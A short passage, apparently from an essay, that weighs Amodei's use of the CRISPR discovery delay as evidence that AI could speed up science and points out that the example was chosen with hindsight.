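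Amodei's best evidence that this could happen is the history of CRISPR. Biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but nobody realised for about another 25 years that it could be used to edit genes. If much of the delay came from a lack of insight rather than a lack of experiments, a machine with every skill might have avoided it. But CRISPR is a famous success that Amodei chose with hindsight, and it doesn't show how many other discoveries were delayed only because nobody had thought of them.
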